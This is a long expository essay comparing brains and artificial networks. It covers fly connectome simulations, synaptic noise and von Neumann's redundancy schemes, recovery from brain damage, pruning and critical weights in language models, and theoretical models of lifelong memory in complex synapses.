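In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They modeled every neuron as the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection was the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a single constant used for the entire brain. Whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory depended on which neurotransmitter the sending cell probably used. The researchers did not train the network on any task.

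When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the units that responded included cells that real flies use to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the researchers checked by using light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. Other predictions were about how tastes interact and the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. About 90% of the predictions they tested were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because some predictions were that a neuron would have no effect, which was likely to be right anyway since most neurons have little to do with feeding.

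The model's failures come partly from what it leaves out. Its units are silent until something excites them, so it cannot show inhibition quieting a neuron that was already active. It also lacks direct electrical connections between cells. Because it has no chemicals that signal hunger, a starved fly and a full one would respond to sugar in the same way. Feeding and grooming are largely inborn, so the number of synapses may be a better guide to connection strength in these circuits than in a mammal's cortex, where much more depends on learning.

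Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They knew the wiring of 64 cell types but not the cells' electrical properties, so they estimated those properties by training the network to detect movement in video. Cells of the same type shared the same properties, which left only 734 adjustable numbers for about 45,000 simple neurons. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including those showing that cells called T4 and T5 respond to movement in particular directions.

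The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, which did not all reach the same solution. Some detected motion reasonably well with cells that preferred the wrong direction. Even a version whose cells prefer the right direction can compute it differently from the fly. In 2022, Lukas Groschner and colleagues found that a real T4 cell multiplies two of its inputs, an operation the model's units lack. The model's T4 cells become selective for direction by adding their inputs and applying a threshold. A simple unit can therefore detect direction in this circuit, although it may do so less well than the real cell in conditions the researchers did not test.

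Later work showed that wiring alone does not determine a network's activity. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks with identical connections but neurons with different properties. When one network was trained to copy the other's output, its internal activity often remained quite different. Recording a small share of the neurons removed most of the uncertainty about that activity. The properties of individual neurons clearly mattered in these networks, but each neuron was still simple, with only a few adjustable parameters.

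Researchers have also extended the models to movement. In 2025, a team at the University of Washington simulated the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs, and identified a circuit of three neurons that could produce a walking rhythm. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model steered the body through a few output neurons, while separate software calculated the leg movements. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that simple units can select among a few inborn actions than that they can control a whole animal.

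## How much of the brain is insurance against noise and damage

The units in the simulated fly brains always calculated correctly. Real synapses are unreliable and some neurons die, so a brain may need more neurons, or more complex ones, than its tasks alone would require.

### Synapses that often fail

At most synapses, a spike has only about a 50% chance of releasing transmitter, though the chance ranges from under 10% to over 90%, according to the review *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*. Even very dependable connections, such as those between nerves and muscles, consist of many unreliable release sites.

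The brain could use extra sites to make every connection dependable, but it often doesn't. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives a release probability of about 0.7 for connections with one site, 0.25 to 0.4 for those with four, and about 0.1 for those with ten. If the sites act independently, the chance that at least one of them releases transmitter is

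one site: 0.70

four sites at 0.3 each: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

ten sites at 0.1 each: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

On these figures, a connection with ten sites is no more reliable than one with a single site. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* also puts the chance of complete failure at 30 to 40%, even with as many as ten sites. Raising the release probability at each of the ten sites to 0.3 would cut that chance to about 3%, so these connections seem to fail more often than their parts require. Carlsmith suspects that limited resources explain much of the unreliability, although noise may also have benefits.

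A neuron can tolerate these failures because it adds up many inputs. If spikes arrive at 100 synapses and each has an independent 50% chance of getting through, an average of 50 will, with a standard deviation of 5, or 10% of the average. With 400 synapses, the standard deviation is 5% of the average. An artificial unit also adds up its inputs, so it would get the same protection.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

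John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. He presented the results in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956.

One way to guard against errors is to do every step three times and take a majority vote. But the parts that count the votes can fail too, so the voting has to happen at every step, and each extra step in the chain roughly triples the number of parts. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a number von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

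Von Neumann's more practical method carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. If at least 93% of the lines are active, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are active, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few failed lines therefore don't change the signal's meaning, but errors build up as bundles are combined. Two bundles that each have 3% of their lines wrong can produce one with about 6% wrong.

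The machine therefore needs a restoring stage after each operation. One version shuffles the lines and sets each new line by a majority vote among three old ones. If a share α of the old lines is active, the share of new lines that will be active is about

3α² − 2α³

A bundle with 80% of its lines active goes to 90% after one round of voting and 97% after two, while a bundle at 20% falls to 10% and then 3%. The shuffling matters because voting helps only if the three lines in each vote fail independently.

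Von Neumann calculated how large the bundles must be if each part fails in 0.5% of its operations. The table uses a later editor's recalculated figures, which differ slightly from the originals.

| Lines in each bundle | Chance that an operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. For the human nervous system, von Neumann assumed 10¹³ parts, each acting ten times a second, and one serious error every 10,000 years. That requires about 28,000 lines per bundle, or 23,000 after allowing for the fact that a bundled system performs fewer separate operations.

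These figures suggest that the brain doesn't work like this. The scheme uses three parts for every line, so with bundles of 20,000 lines, 86 billion neurons could do the work of only

86 billion ÷ (3 × 20,000) ≈ 1.4 million reliable units

That is not many more than the number of neurons in a honeybee's brain. Von Neumann also thought the scheme followed a fixed plan too rigidly and that the nervous system seemed more flexible.

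If parts fail in more than 1.07% of their operations, no bundle in this scheme is large enough to make the machine dependable. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than real brains were likely to have.

But von Neumann's parts have only two or three inputs, while neurons have thousands. If each input is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three inputs is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote among 101 is almost never wrong. A brain that pools many inputs at each step can therefore tolerate less reliable parts and needs far less copying. It still has to protect stored information, though. Gács (1986), in a later study of the same problem, stressed that information held in unreliable parts decays unless something actively maintains it. A neuron's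 constant self-repair provides some of that maintenance.

### How much noise averaging can remove

Suppose N neurons all carry the same signal, each with random noise of variance s², and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of r. The variance of their average combines N individual variances with N(N − 1) shared terms:

[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] ÷ N² = s² [(1 − r)/N + r]

If the noise is independent, r is zero, and averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance to 0.01 s², while averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0001 s². If r is 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance only to 0.109 s², and 10,000 to about 0.100 s². The extra 9,900 neurons make little difference in the second case because averaging cannot remove noise that the neurons share.

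Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) used this reasoning in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* to explain why a single neuron can often detect a subtle change about as well as the trained observer, although the observer's brain could average over many neurons. They recorded pairs of neurons at the same time and found an average correlation of 0.12. Even this small correlation severely limits what a large group can signal.

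Later work showed that the limit depends on how the rest of the brain uses the signals. Suppose one group of N neurons responds to movement to the left and another group of N to movement to the right, and every pair of cells has the same noise correlation, r. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the shared noise. The variance of the difference is

2s²(1 − r)/N

This keeps falling as N grows. With r at 0.1, it is 0.018 s² for groups of 100 and 0.00018 s² for groups of 10,000.

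Some noise cannot be cancelled this way because it looks exactly like a change in the outside world. If noise in the eye makes a vertical line appear slightly tilted, every neuron further along responds as if the line were tilted. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* makes the related point that a large group of neurons fed by a much smaller one can't hold more information than it receives.

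Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) looked for a limit of this kind in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*. They showed moving stripes to four mice and recorded from about 330 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process sight. They fitted the amount of information about the direction of movement with the formula

I(N) = 1 ÷ [1/(cN) + 1/I_max]

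Here c is the information each neuron adds when there are few of them, and I_max is the limit for a very large group. Reaching half of I_max takes I_max/c neurons, and reaching 95% takes 19 times as many. They predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information, although the area has hundreds of thousands.

In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) concluded instead that correlated noise sets no upper limit on the information neurons carry, although the eye still does. In recordings of roughly 18,000 to 21,000 neurons from the same area in each of five mice viewing stripes at slightly different angles, the information kept growing, but more slowly than the number of neurons (N). In one mouse, it grew in proportion to about N^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons added 43%. After a correction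 for the limited number of trials, the average figures for the five mice imply a gain of about 64% per doubling.

Both studies extrapolate beyond the neurons they recorded. Moosavi and colleagues recorded far more neurons, which makes their trend more convincing, but in both studies each added neuron contributes less than the one before. The need to reduce noise can therefore justify averaging over hundreds of neurons, and perhaps many thousands, but not an unlimited number. The extra neurons are not necessarily spare, because one that adds little information about the angle of a line may add a lot about its colour, position or movement.

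### Different settings with the same result

A brain can also be robust because many different arrangements of its parts work equally well, a property biologists call degeneracy. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied it in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, using a three-cell model of the rhythm-producing stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. They simulated all 20.25 million combinations of 150 sets of cell properties and 135,000 sets of synapse strengths.

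About a fifth of the versions produced roughly the right kind of rhythm, and about 450,000 (2.2%) met all 15 criteria based on recordings from real lobsters. Versions with almost identical rhythms could have very different synapses and ion channels. Such a circuit does not need exact settings, and a change in one part can make up for a change in another.

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether the modelling shows that real circuits vary this much. Measurements provide some evidence that they do. In 2006, Marder's laboratory found that particular ion currents in the same identified crab neuron differed two- to fourfold in strength between animals. Degeneracy also has limits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that 100 versions of the circuit with similar output withstood changes in their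 synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels.

This last result suggests that the neurons' internal mechanisms are largely responsible for keeping the rhythm going. But degeneracy doesn't require complicated cells. A common type of artificial unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged. If you double such a unit's bias and input weights and halve its output weights, the rest of the network receives the same signal as before. Networks trained from different random starting weights also routinely reach about the same accuracy with different final weights. The stomach circuit's three neurons can produce one rhythm in many ways because the cells are complex, whereas a network of simple units gets its alternatives from having many units.

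### Spare copies and reorganisation

If a brain keeps working after damage, it may have had a spare copy of the damaged part, or the surviving cells may have changed to take over the work. Timing helps distinguish them, because a spare copy is available at once, while reorganisation usually takes days or longer.

An experiment with mice found that the brain can hold a spare copy of a plan for movement. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that researchers taught mice to move their tongues in a certain way for a treat, then briefly silenced the part of one hemisphere that was holding the plan. The memory disappeared but came back within a few seconds, restored by a copy in the other hemisphere. When the researchers silenced both sides, it did not return. According to the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, the scientists behind the work, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann, think the brain consists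 of modules that together maintain important functions during a disturbance.

In *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex* (2025), Noda, Kienle and colleagues destroyed individual neurons and found reorganisation instead. They recorded how cells in the hearing area of mice responded to 34 sounds, then used a laser to kill 30 to 40 of the most responsive cells in each mouse. The killed cells were about 3% of those recorded, but probably about a quarter of the responsive ones, because only 10 to 14% of cells responded to the sounds at any one time.

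The next day, the surviving neurons responded less consistently, and the pattern of similarities between their responses to different sounds was weaker. The pattern recovered within three days. Most of the recovery came from neurons that had not previously responded to the sounds. Killing a similar number of unresponsive neurons had little effect, while killing inhibitory neurons caused a longer disturbance.

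With enough exact copies of the dead cells, the responses should not have changed even for a day. The unresponsive neurons were more like reserves that had to change before they could help. This kind of backup needs cells that can adjust their own activity and synapses, so some of a neuron's complexity may be there to make recovery possible.

### Damage to human brains

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement. Half or more of these neurons have gone by the time the first movement symptoms appear, according to the FoundMyFitness podcast page *How loss of dopamine-producing neurons affects brain circuitry and behavior*. Some researchers estimate a smaller loss of cells, about 30%, but a larger loss of the endings through which they release dopamine. On either estimate, the brain copes with heavy losses for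 years before movement symptoms appear.

Part of the reason is that these cells resemble copies of one another. *Redundant dopaminergic activity may enable compensatory axonal sprouting* explains that many dopamine neurons respond similarly to rewards and other important events, and that each axon branches widely. Dopamine also spreads beyond the synapse. Because so many cells carry the same signal, surviving cells can help an area that has lost its dopamine supply by growing new branches into it, even though this does not restore the original wiring. Neurons that carry detailed information about a face or a word are less likely to be interchangeable.

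*New study reveals how the brain reorganizes itself in early Parkinson's disease*, from the Pacific Parkinson's Research Institute, describes a small study in which less affected brain areas seemed to make up for those that had lost the most dopamine. Areas that normally handle separate jobs, such as particular movements and thinking, became less clearly separated. Jon Stoessl, who led the study, told the Centre for Brain Health that these changes may contribute to later symptoms. If so, the areas that took over were not spare, because the extra work interfered with their usual jobs.

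Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy in children. Many of these children develop full language and thinking skills, according to The Scientist's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks*, although some have lasting problems with language, movement or the senses. They typically have a weak hand on the side opposite the affected hemisphere and cannot see one half of the scene in front of them. Brain scans of six adults who had the operation as children showed stronger connections between several brain networks than in other adults.

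These cases do not show that half a brain is spare. Lynn Paul, a neuroscientist who helped study the six adults, pointed out that the healthy hemisphere had already taken on extra work before the operation. The damage was also early, and a young brain can reorganise far more than an adult one. In most adults, a large sudden injury to the left hemisphere seriously impairs language, even when the right hemisphere is intact.

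The speed of the damage matters in adults too. Some brain tumours widen by only about four millimetres a year. They can invade areas important for speech or movement while the patient still speaks and moves almost normally, and surgeons can sometimes remove the affected tissue without causing severe lasting problems. A stroke that destroys the same speech area within hours can leave someone unable to speak. In animal experiments, removing tissue in two operations some time apart often does less harm than removing it all at once.

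James Keidel and colleagues reproduced this difference in an artificial network in 2010. Sudden damage caused a much larger deficit than gradual damage, during which the network could keep learning. The network had only simple units, so this kind of recovery does not require complex cells. The network did need a way to change its weights during the damage.

Very small strokes show how little spare capacity some parts of the brain have. Doctors call a stroke lacunar if it destroys a small area deep in the brain, usually less than 15 millimetres across. A sphere of that size has a volume of

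π/6 × 1.5³ ≈ 1.8 cubic centimetres

That is about 0.15% of a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres. But if it falls on the densely packed fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, it can leave one side of the body weak for life. The neurons that plan the movement may survive, but their axons run side by side and fail together. Copies of this kind protect against random noise, which affects each one independently, but not against an injury that destroys them all at once.

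### What artificial networks can lose

Artificial networks also contain many unnecessary weights. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues cut the image-recognition network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without reducing its accuracy. They removed the connections with the smallest weights and then retrained the rest, a process called pruning.

Large language models can still work well after losing many of their weights, even without full retraining. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed up to 60% of the weights of a 175-billion-weight model with hardly any effect on how well it predicted text. Their method adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each removal. When they deleted the smallest weights without adjusting the others, the same model got noticeably worse after losing about 10% and failed completely beyond 30%. So many of the weights that pruning removes are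 expendable only if the rest of the network changes, much as the mice's hearing recovered only after other neurons changed.

The number of spare weights also depends on the test. Tian Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that shrinking a language model by more than 30% clearly reduced its ability to recall facts from its training, but it could still use information in the prompt after a reduction of 60 to 70%. A weight, like a visual neuron, can therefore be needed for one task but not for another.

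Pruning also overstates how much random damage a network can survive, because engineers choose which weights to remove. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues removed a single weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Its average score on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would achieve, and it could no longer produce sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered the score by a few percentage points at most.

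The critical weight is in an early layer, where it produces an extremely large signal that later layers keep receiving. Without this signal, the model gives far too much probability to common words and punctuation. Restoring the signal without the weight recovered about 42% of the lost score, so the weight must also matter in other ways. The models Yu and colleagues examined each had at most six such weights.

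In 2025, Zixuan Qin and colleagues reported a similar weakness in larger models, including one with 72 billion weights. Disabling a very small set of critical units made the model collapse abruptly instead of getting steadily worse. The networks are still robust to most random faults, which would rarely hit one of these units. If six of a network's 7 billion weights are critical, losing 1,000 weights at random has less than a one in a million chance of including any of them.

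Small strokes show that the brain has critical places too, but no single synapse in the human cortex is known to be as important as that one weight. Synapses fail often and change a lot, so a brain that depended on one would not last long. Ordinary training does not discourage an artificial network from depending on one weight, because its weights never fail while it is learning.

### What it would cost to make simple units as robust

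Engineers could protect the critical weight in Llama-7B by making ten identical copies of the unit that feeds it and dividing each copy's outgoing weights by ten. The total signal would stay the same, but losing the critical weight from one copy would reduce its effect by only 10%. Each copy needs about 12,000 weights, so the nine extra copies would add about 110,000, or less than 0.002% of the model. But protecting every unit this way would make the layers several times larger.

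Training can also spread the work more evenly across a network's units. In a method called dropout, which Nitish Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014, the program switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, at each training step. No unit can then depend on any other particular unit. They found that training this way typically takes two to three times as long. They intended dropout to help networks handle new examples, but it also trains a network to work with parts missing.

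Changing the network's design may also help. In 2025, Zihan Qiu and colleagues added a control to the part of language models that decides which earlier words to use. The models performed better and no longer produced such extreme internal signals. They may still have had critical weights, but the result suggests that dependence on a few huge signals comes from a particular design rather than a general weakness of simple units.

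Brains may protect information from errors with fewer neurons than copying would need. Grid cells, which are neurons involved in navigation, fire when an animal is at regularly spaced places, and the spacing differs between groups of cells. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work showing that this arrangement can correct errors. In a simplified version, an animal can be at any of 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, and three groups of cells record the remainders after dividing the position by 3, 5 and 7. Position 8 gives remainders of 2, 3 and 1. If noise changes the last remainder to 4, the smallest number that fits all three is 53, which is not a possible position, so the error can be detected. Correcting it would take more groups, but still far fewer cells than copying every position many times.

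Whitehouse and colleagues also cite research by Alexander Zlokapa and colleagues, who used codes like these to build artificial networks that compute reliably with faulty units. As in von Neumann's scheme, the method works only if the units' error rate is below a threshold. Zlokapa and colleagues found that this threshold was of the same order of magnitude as the noise in real neurons. A network of simple units can therefore be reliable in principle even if the units are about as noisy as neurons, although the extra units take up space and use energy.

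AI systems need little of this protection because chips make so few errors. A common type of computer memory stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more bits, which is enough to correct any single wrong bit in the group. For larger failures, engineers save copies of the network and replace the broken machine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, hardware faults caused most of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The system still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training because it could restart from a saved copy.

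A brain cannot back up its synapses or replace damaged tissue with a new part that already has the right connections. If a stroke destroys the only tissue that held a skill, the surviving neurons have to learn it again.

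## What learning for a lifetime requires of neurons and synapses

Neurons can relearn a lost skill only if their synapses still change easily, but a synapse that changes easily soon loses what it stored. Yet people can remember details they saw only once, and *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* notes that human forgetting is gradual and that some memories last for decades. Theorists have calculated what such memory requires of synapses, and their results are the strongest formal argument that complexity inside a neuron is useful.

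### Why new memories erase old ones

Models from the 1980s suggested that a network with very simple synapses could hold a huge number of memories. In the early 1990s, Daniel Amit led a project to build such a network on an electronic chip. As Fusi (2021) recounts in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. In the models, synapses could grow stronger without limit, which no physical part can do.

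To see the problem, suppose each of N synapses is either weak (−1) or strong (+1). A new memory gives every synapse a random target state, and each synapse moves to its target with probability q. To test for the memory, multiply each synapse's state by its target and add the results. The synapses that moved contribute about qN in total, while the others match their targets only by chance and cancel out on average. For a pattern the network never stored, the sum would average zero, with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore qN ÷ √N, or q√N.

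Each later memory resets a given synapse with probability q, which erases whatever the synapse stored before. The share of synapses that escape t later memories is (1 − q)^t, so

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ q√N × (1 − q)^t

Suppose a memory is lost once this ratio falls below 1. With 100 million synapses and q at 1/2, the ratio starts at 5,000 and halves with every new memory. It is 1.2 after 12 new memories and 0.6 after 13. With 100 times as many synapses, the original memory would last through only three or four more new ones.

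Slower synapses last longer. For small q, the ratio reaches 1 at about

t = ln(q√N) ÷ q

The lifetime is longest when q = e/√N, where e is about 2.718. It is then √N/e, or about 3,700 memories. But each memory changes only one synapse in 3,700, so the ratio starts at 2.7. The trace is barely detectable even when new, and a vague reminder would probably not be enough to retrieve it.

Giving synapses more than two strengths has a limited benefit. According to Fusi, m strengths multiply the lifetime by at most m², which is 676 for the roughly 26 strengths of a biological synapse. The lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses, and the starting ratio becomes m times smaller.

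### Synapses that learn at several speeds

In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a synapse whose readiness to change depends on its history. In their "cascade" model, a synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has several hidden states. If a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it stays equally strong but moves to a hidden state that is harder to reverse. If each step halves q, the probability that a weakening signal weakens the synapse, ten steps make that probability about 1,000 times smaller.

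In the cascade model, the memory signal fades in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. The starting ratio and the lifetime both grow roughly with √N, so a memory can be strong at first and still last. However, Fusi (2017) notes in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* that both grow at the same rates in a mixture of ordinary two-state synapses, some fast and some slow. The cascade model performs considerably better than the mixture, but its advantage does not keep growing with brain size.

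*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) describes a synapse that does improve the growth rate. The synapse behaves like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and the other levels are hidden variables, which could correspond to slower chemical processes. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to the first beaker, and weakening it removes some. The liquid then spreads slowly along the row. After a long series of strengthenings, the later beakers are well filled, so a single weakening lowers the level in the first beaker only until liquid flows back into it.

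Each beaker is twice as large as the one before it, and each tube is half as wide, so the first beaker reacts at once and the last one extremely slowly. The memory signal fades as 1/√t. After 10,000 later memories it has fallen to about a hundredth of its starting size, whereas a signal that fades as 1/t would have fallen to a ten-thousandth.

With m beakers, this slow fading continues for about 2^(2m+1) memories, so each extra beaker makes it last four times as long. It lasts for about 2 million memories with 10 beakers and about 34 million with 12. At one new memory a minute, day and night, 34 million memories would take 64 years.

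Memories can't fade much more slowly than this if synapses have a limited range. The strength of a synapse is the sum of its past changes, each reduced according to its age. If the changes are random and equally large, and fade as 1/√t, the variance of their sum is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

After 34 million memories the variance is only about 18, so a typical synapse is about four changes away from its middle strength. If the changes did not fade, the variance would be 34 million and a typical synapse would be nearly 6,000 changes away.

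In a large enough network, the memory lifetime grows in proportion to N/log N, while the starting ratio is still roughly proportional to √N. Benna and Fusi calculate that for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, this could extend the memory lifetime by a factor of almost 10 million over earlier models. The hidden variables don't need to be precise. In one simulation with 12 hidden variables, the synapse performed almost as well when the slowest had two levels as when every variable had 35.

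According to Fusi, Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli proved in 2013 that, for a very broad class of synapses with two strengths and M internal states, the memory lifetime of N synapses cannot exceed roughly √N × M. Twelve hidden variables with two levels each provide 4,096 internal states, so a few crude variables can raise this limit a great deal.

### When simple synapses would do as well

The argument for complex synapses depends on synapses having limited precision. Fusi's comparison of models shows that in a network of N synapses, memories can last for a time proportional to N without any hidden variables if each synapse has about √N possible strengths. For 100 million synapses, this is about 10,000 strengths per synapse. A biological synapse may have only 26, but a 16-bit number in a computer has 65,536 possible values. A digital network could therefore get much of the benefit of complex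 synapses by storing each weight more precisely.

The calculation also assumes that every memory affects every synapse. Suppose each memory affects only 1% of them, and the brain reads only those synapses when it recalls the memory. With 100 million two-state synapses and q at 1/2, the ratio starts at 500 instead of 5,000, but each later memory has only a 0.5% chance of changing a given synapse. The lifetime rises from 12 memories to about 1,240. If each memory affects only 0.01% of the synapses, the ratio starts at 50 and the lifetime is about 78,000 memories.

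*The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* likewise describes sparse activity and complex synapses as alternative ways of extending memory. Fusi finds that when activity is extremely sparse, memory lifetime grows as fast with two-state synapses as with the beaker model. But each memory then holds less information, and only a few neurons in the circuit can be active at a time, which may be realistic for a small local circuit but not for a large one. Overly sparse activity also makes it harder to apply a memory to new situations. Fusi therefore expects brains to combine moderately sparse activity with complex synapses.

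The slow variables could also be in a different part of the brain from the fast ones. In a long-standing theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and later replays its activity to the cortex, which learns slowly. Each synapse could then be simple. But in Fusi's comparison, when a model passes memories from fast two-state synapses to slow ones, memory lifetime grows only as about √N.

Real memories also differ from the random ones in the calculation. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* points out that the earlier work considered memories encountered only once. People encounter the same faces and facts repeatedly and ignore most of what they see. If a brain stores only one experience in 100, each memory needs to survive the storage of only a hundredth as many later ones.

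Other assumptions may make complex synapses look better than they are. The calculation assumes that an observer can read every synapse perfectly, so it gives an upper limit on what a real circuit could recall. Benna and Fusi also found that performance drops drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. The synapses also have to last, because their hidden variables are lost when they disappear. Raman and O'Leary, in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, note that connections in many circuits change substantially over hours to days, mostly without any learning.

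Biological synapses seem to have hidden variables. Researchers have identified more than 1,000 proteins on the receiving side of excitatory synapses in mammals, and fewer than 10% are receptors for neurotransmitters. A synapse also becomes harder to weaken after it has been strengthened many times in a row, as the models predict. According to Fusi, models that fit the experimental results need at least three variables.

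Evidence from behaviour is harder to interpret. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* reports that the cascade model reproduces some features of how choices between rewards change over days. It also notes that separate, interacting memory systems could produce learning at several speeds. Benna and Fusi propose a more direct test, in which experimenters strengthen and weaken a synapse at random about 1,000 times and measure how slowly its strength loses its relationship to earlier values.

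### Why spare synapses can speed up learning

A brain probably has far more synapses than it needs to store what it knows, and the extra ones may speed up learning. Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, trained networks of different sizes on a task that even the smallest could do perfectly. They made the learning rule imperfect, so part of each weight change was unrelated to the task. Larger networks still learned faster and ended with smaller errors.

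Raman and O'Leary compare learning to walking down a mountain in fog, guided only by the slope underfoot. On bumpy ground, the slope in one place is a poor guide to the best direction a few steps later. On average, adding weights smooths the ground, so a step in a slightly wrong direction does less harm.

The result changed when they made every weight drift at random, as the strengths of real synapses do. Each added synapse brings its own drift, and beyond a certain size this outweighs the benefit. If the best size is much larger than the task requires, their formula for it simplifies to

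N_best ≈ T × b × √(a² + b²) ÷ s²

Here a is the useful part of the change in the weights, b is the part unrelated to the task, s is the drift of each synapse and T is the time between updates on the network's performance. If a, b and T are all 1 and s is 0.01, the best size is about 14,000 synapses. Halving the drift raises it to about 57,000.

The published version of the study, which Raman and O'Leary wrote with Adriana Perez Rotondo in 2019, offers one explanation for why a brain might have many redundant connections. The units in these networks were simple, so the result supports having more neurons but doesn't require them to be complex. The formula also shows that steadier synapses help, and some of a synapse's machinery may exist to reduce drift. Raman and O'Leary leave to future work how noisy real synapses are and whether brain circuits are close to the best size.

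Artificial networks benefit from extra weights too. In 2020, Zhuohan Li, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that larger language models reached a given accuracy in fewer training steps. Even when the researchers compressed these models to the size of small ones after training, they were still more accurate than the small ones. An artificial network's weights don't drift, so the upper limit that Raman and O'Leary found for noisy synapses doesn't apply.

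Some of the benefit of a larger network seems to come from giving training more starting points. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image-recognition networks, removed most of the connections and reset the rest to their original random weights. In several cases, the remaining 10 to 20% of the network could learn the task about as well as the whole. When they gave the same connections new random weights, the small networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. A large network is more likely to contain a small one with good starting weights, but nobody knows in advance which one it is.

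Engineers can discard a neural network's extra weights once training ends. Children's brains also lose many synapses as they grow up, but a brain has to keep learning throughout life. That could explain why an adult brain has so many more connections than it seems to need to store what it knows.

### What dendrites may add to learning

More synapses help only if each changes in the right direction. Engineers train most artificial networks by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. A synapse in the brain has no obvious way to get this information. The error signal would have to travel backwards, scaled by the strengths of the forward connections, and might arrive after the activity that caused it had ended. Chemicals such as dopamine can signal that something went well or badly, but they spread slowly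 and reach many synapses at once.

Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argue that dendrites solve this problem. Since part of a dendrite can have a different voltage from the soma, a neuron can hold two signals at once, and its synapses can respond to the difference. In a model from 2014 by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, the dendrite predicts how fast the soma will fire, while other inputs push the soma towards the correct rate. The weight of each synapse on the dendrite then changes in proportion to

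(actual firing rate − predicted firing rate) × input rate

If the soma fires 12 times a second, the dendrite predicts 8 and the input arrives 5 times a second, the change in the synapse's strength is proportional to (12 − 8) × 5, or 20. Once the dendrite predicts 12, the synapse stops changing.

A network with several layers also has to pass errors from one neuron to another. Some of the models von Hünerbein and colleagues review do this with bursts, groups of spikes in quick succession. The total number of single spikes and bursts carries the neuron's ordinary signal, and the proportion of bursts carries the error. If 20% of these events are normally bursts, three bursts among ten events is one more than usual and signals an error of +1. Synapses that weaken quickly with rapid use respond to a burst much as they do to a single spike, so they pass on the ordinary signal. Synapses that strengthen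 with rapid use respond mainly to bursts, so they pass on the error.

These burst models have learned only small tasks, such as exclusive-or, when built with realistic spikes, but versions that replace the spikes with smoothly varying rates can classify difficult images. In one experiment, the proportion of bursts in living animals resembled an error signal, which gives the models some biological support. But the models need the backward connections to match the forward ones in strength, and the best-performing version uses separate positive and negative bursts, for which there is little evidence.

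Von Hünerbein and colleagues go further and argue that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning that uses only information available at each synapse. Their argument concerns how a brain learns its synaptic weights. Comparisons between a neuron and a deep network leave out this process.

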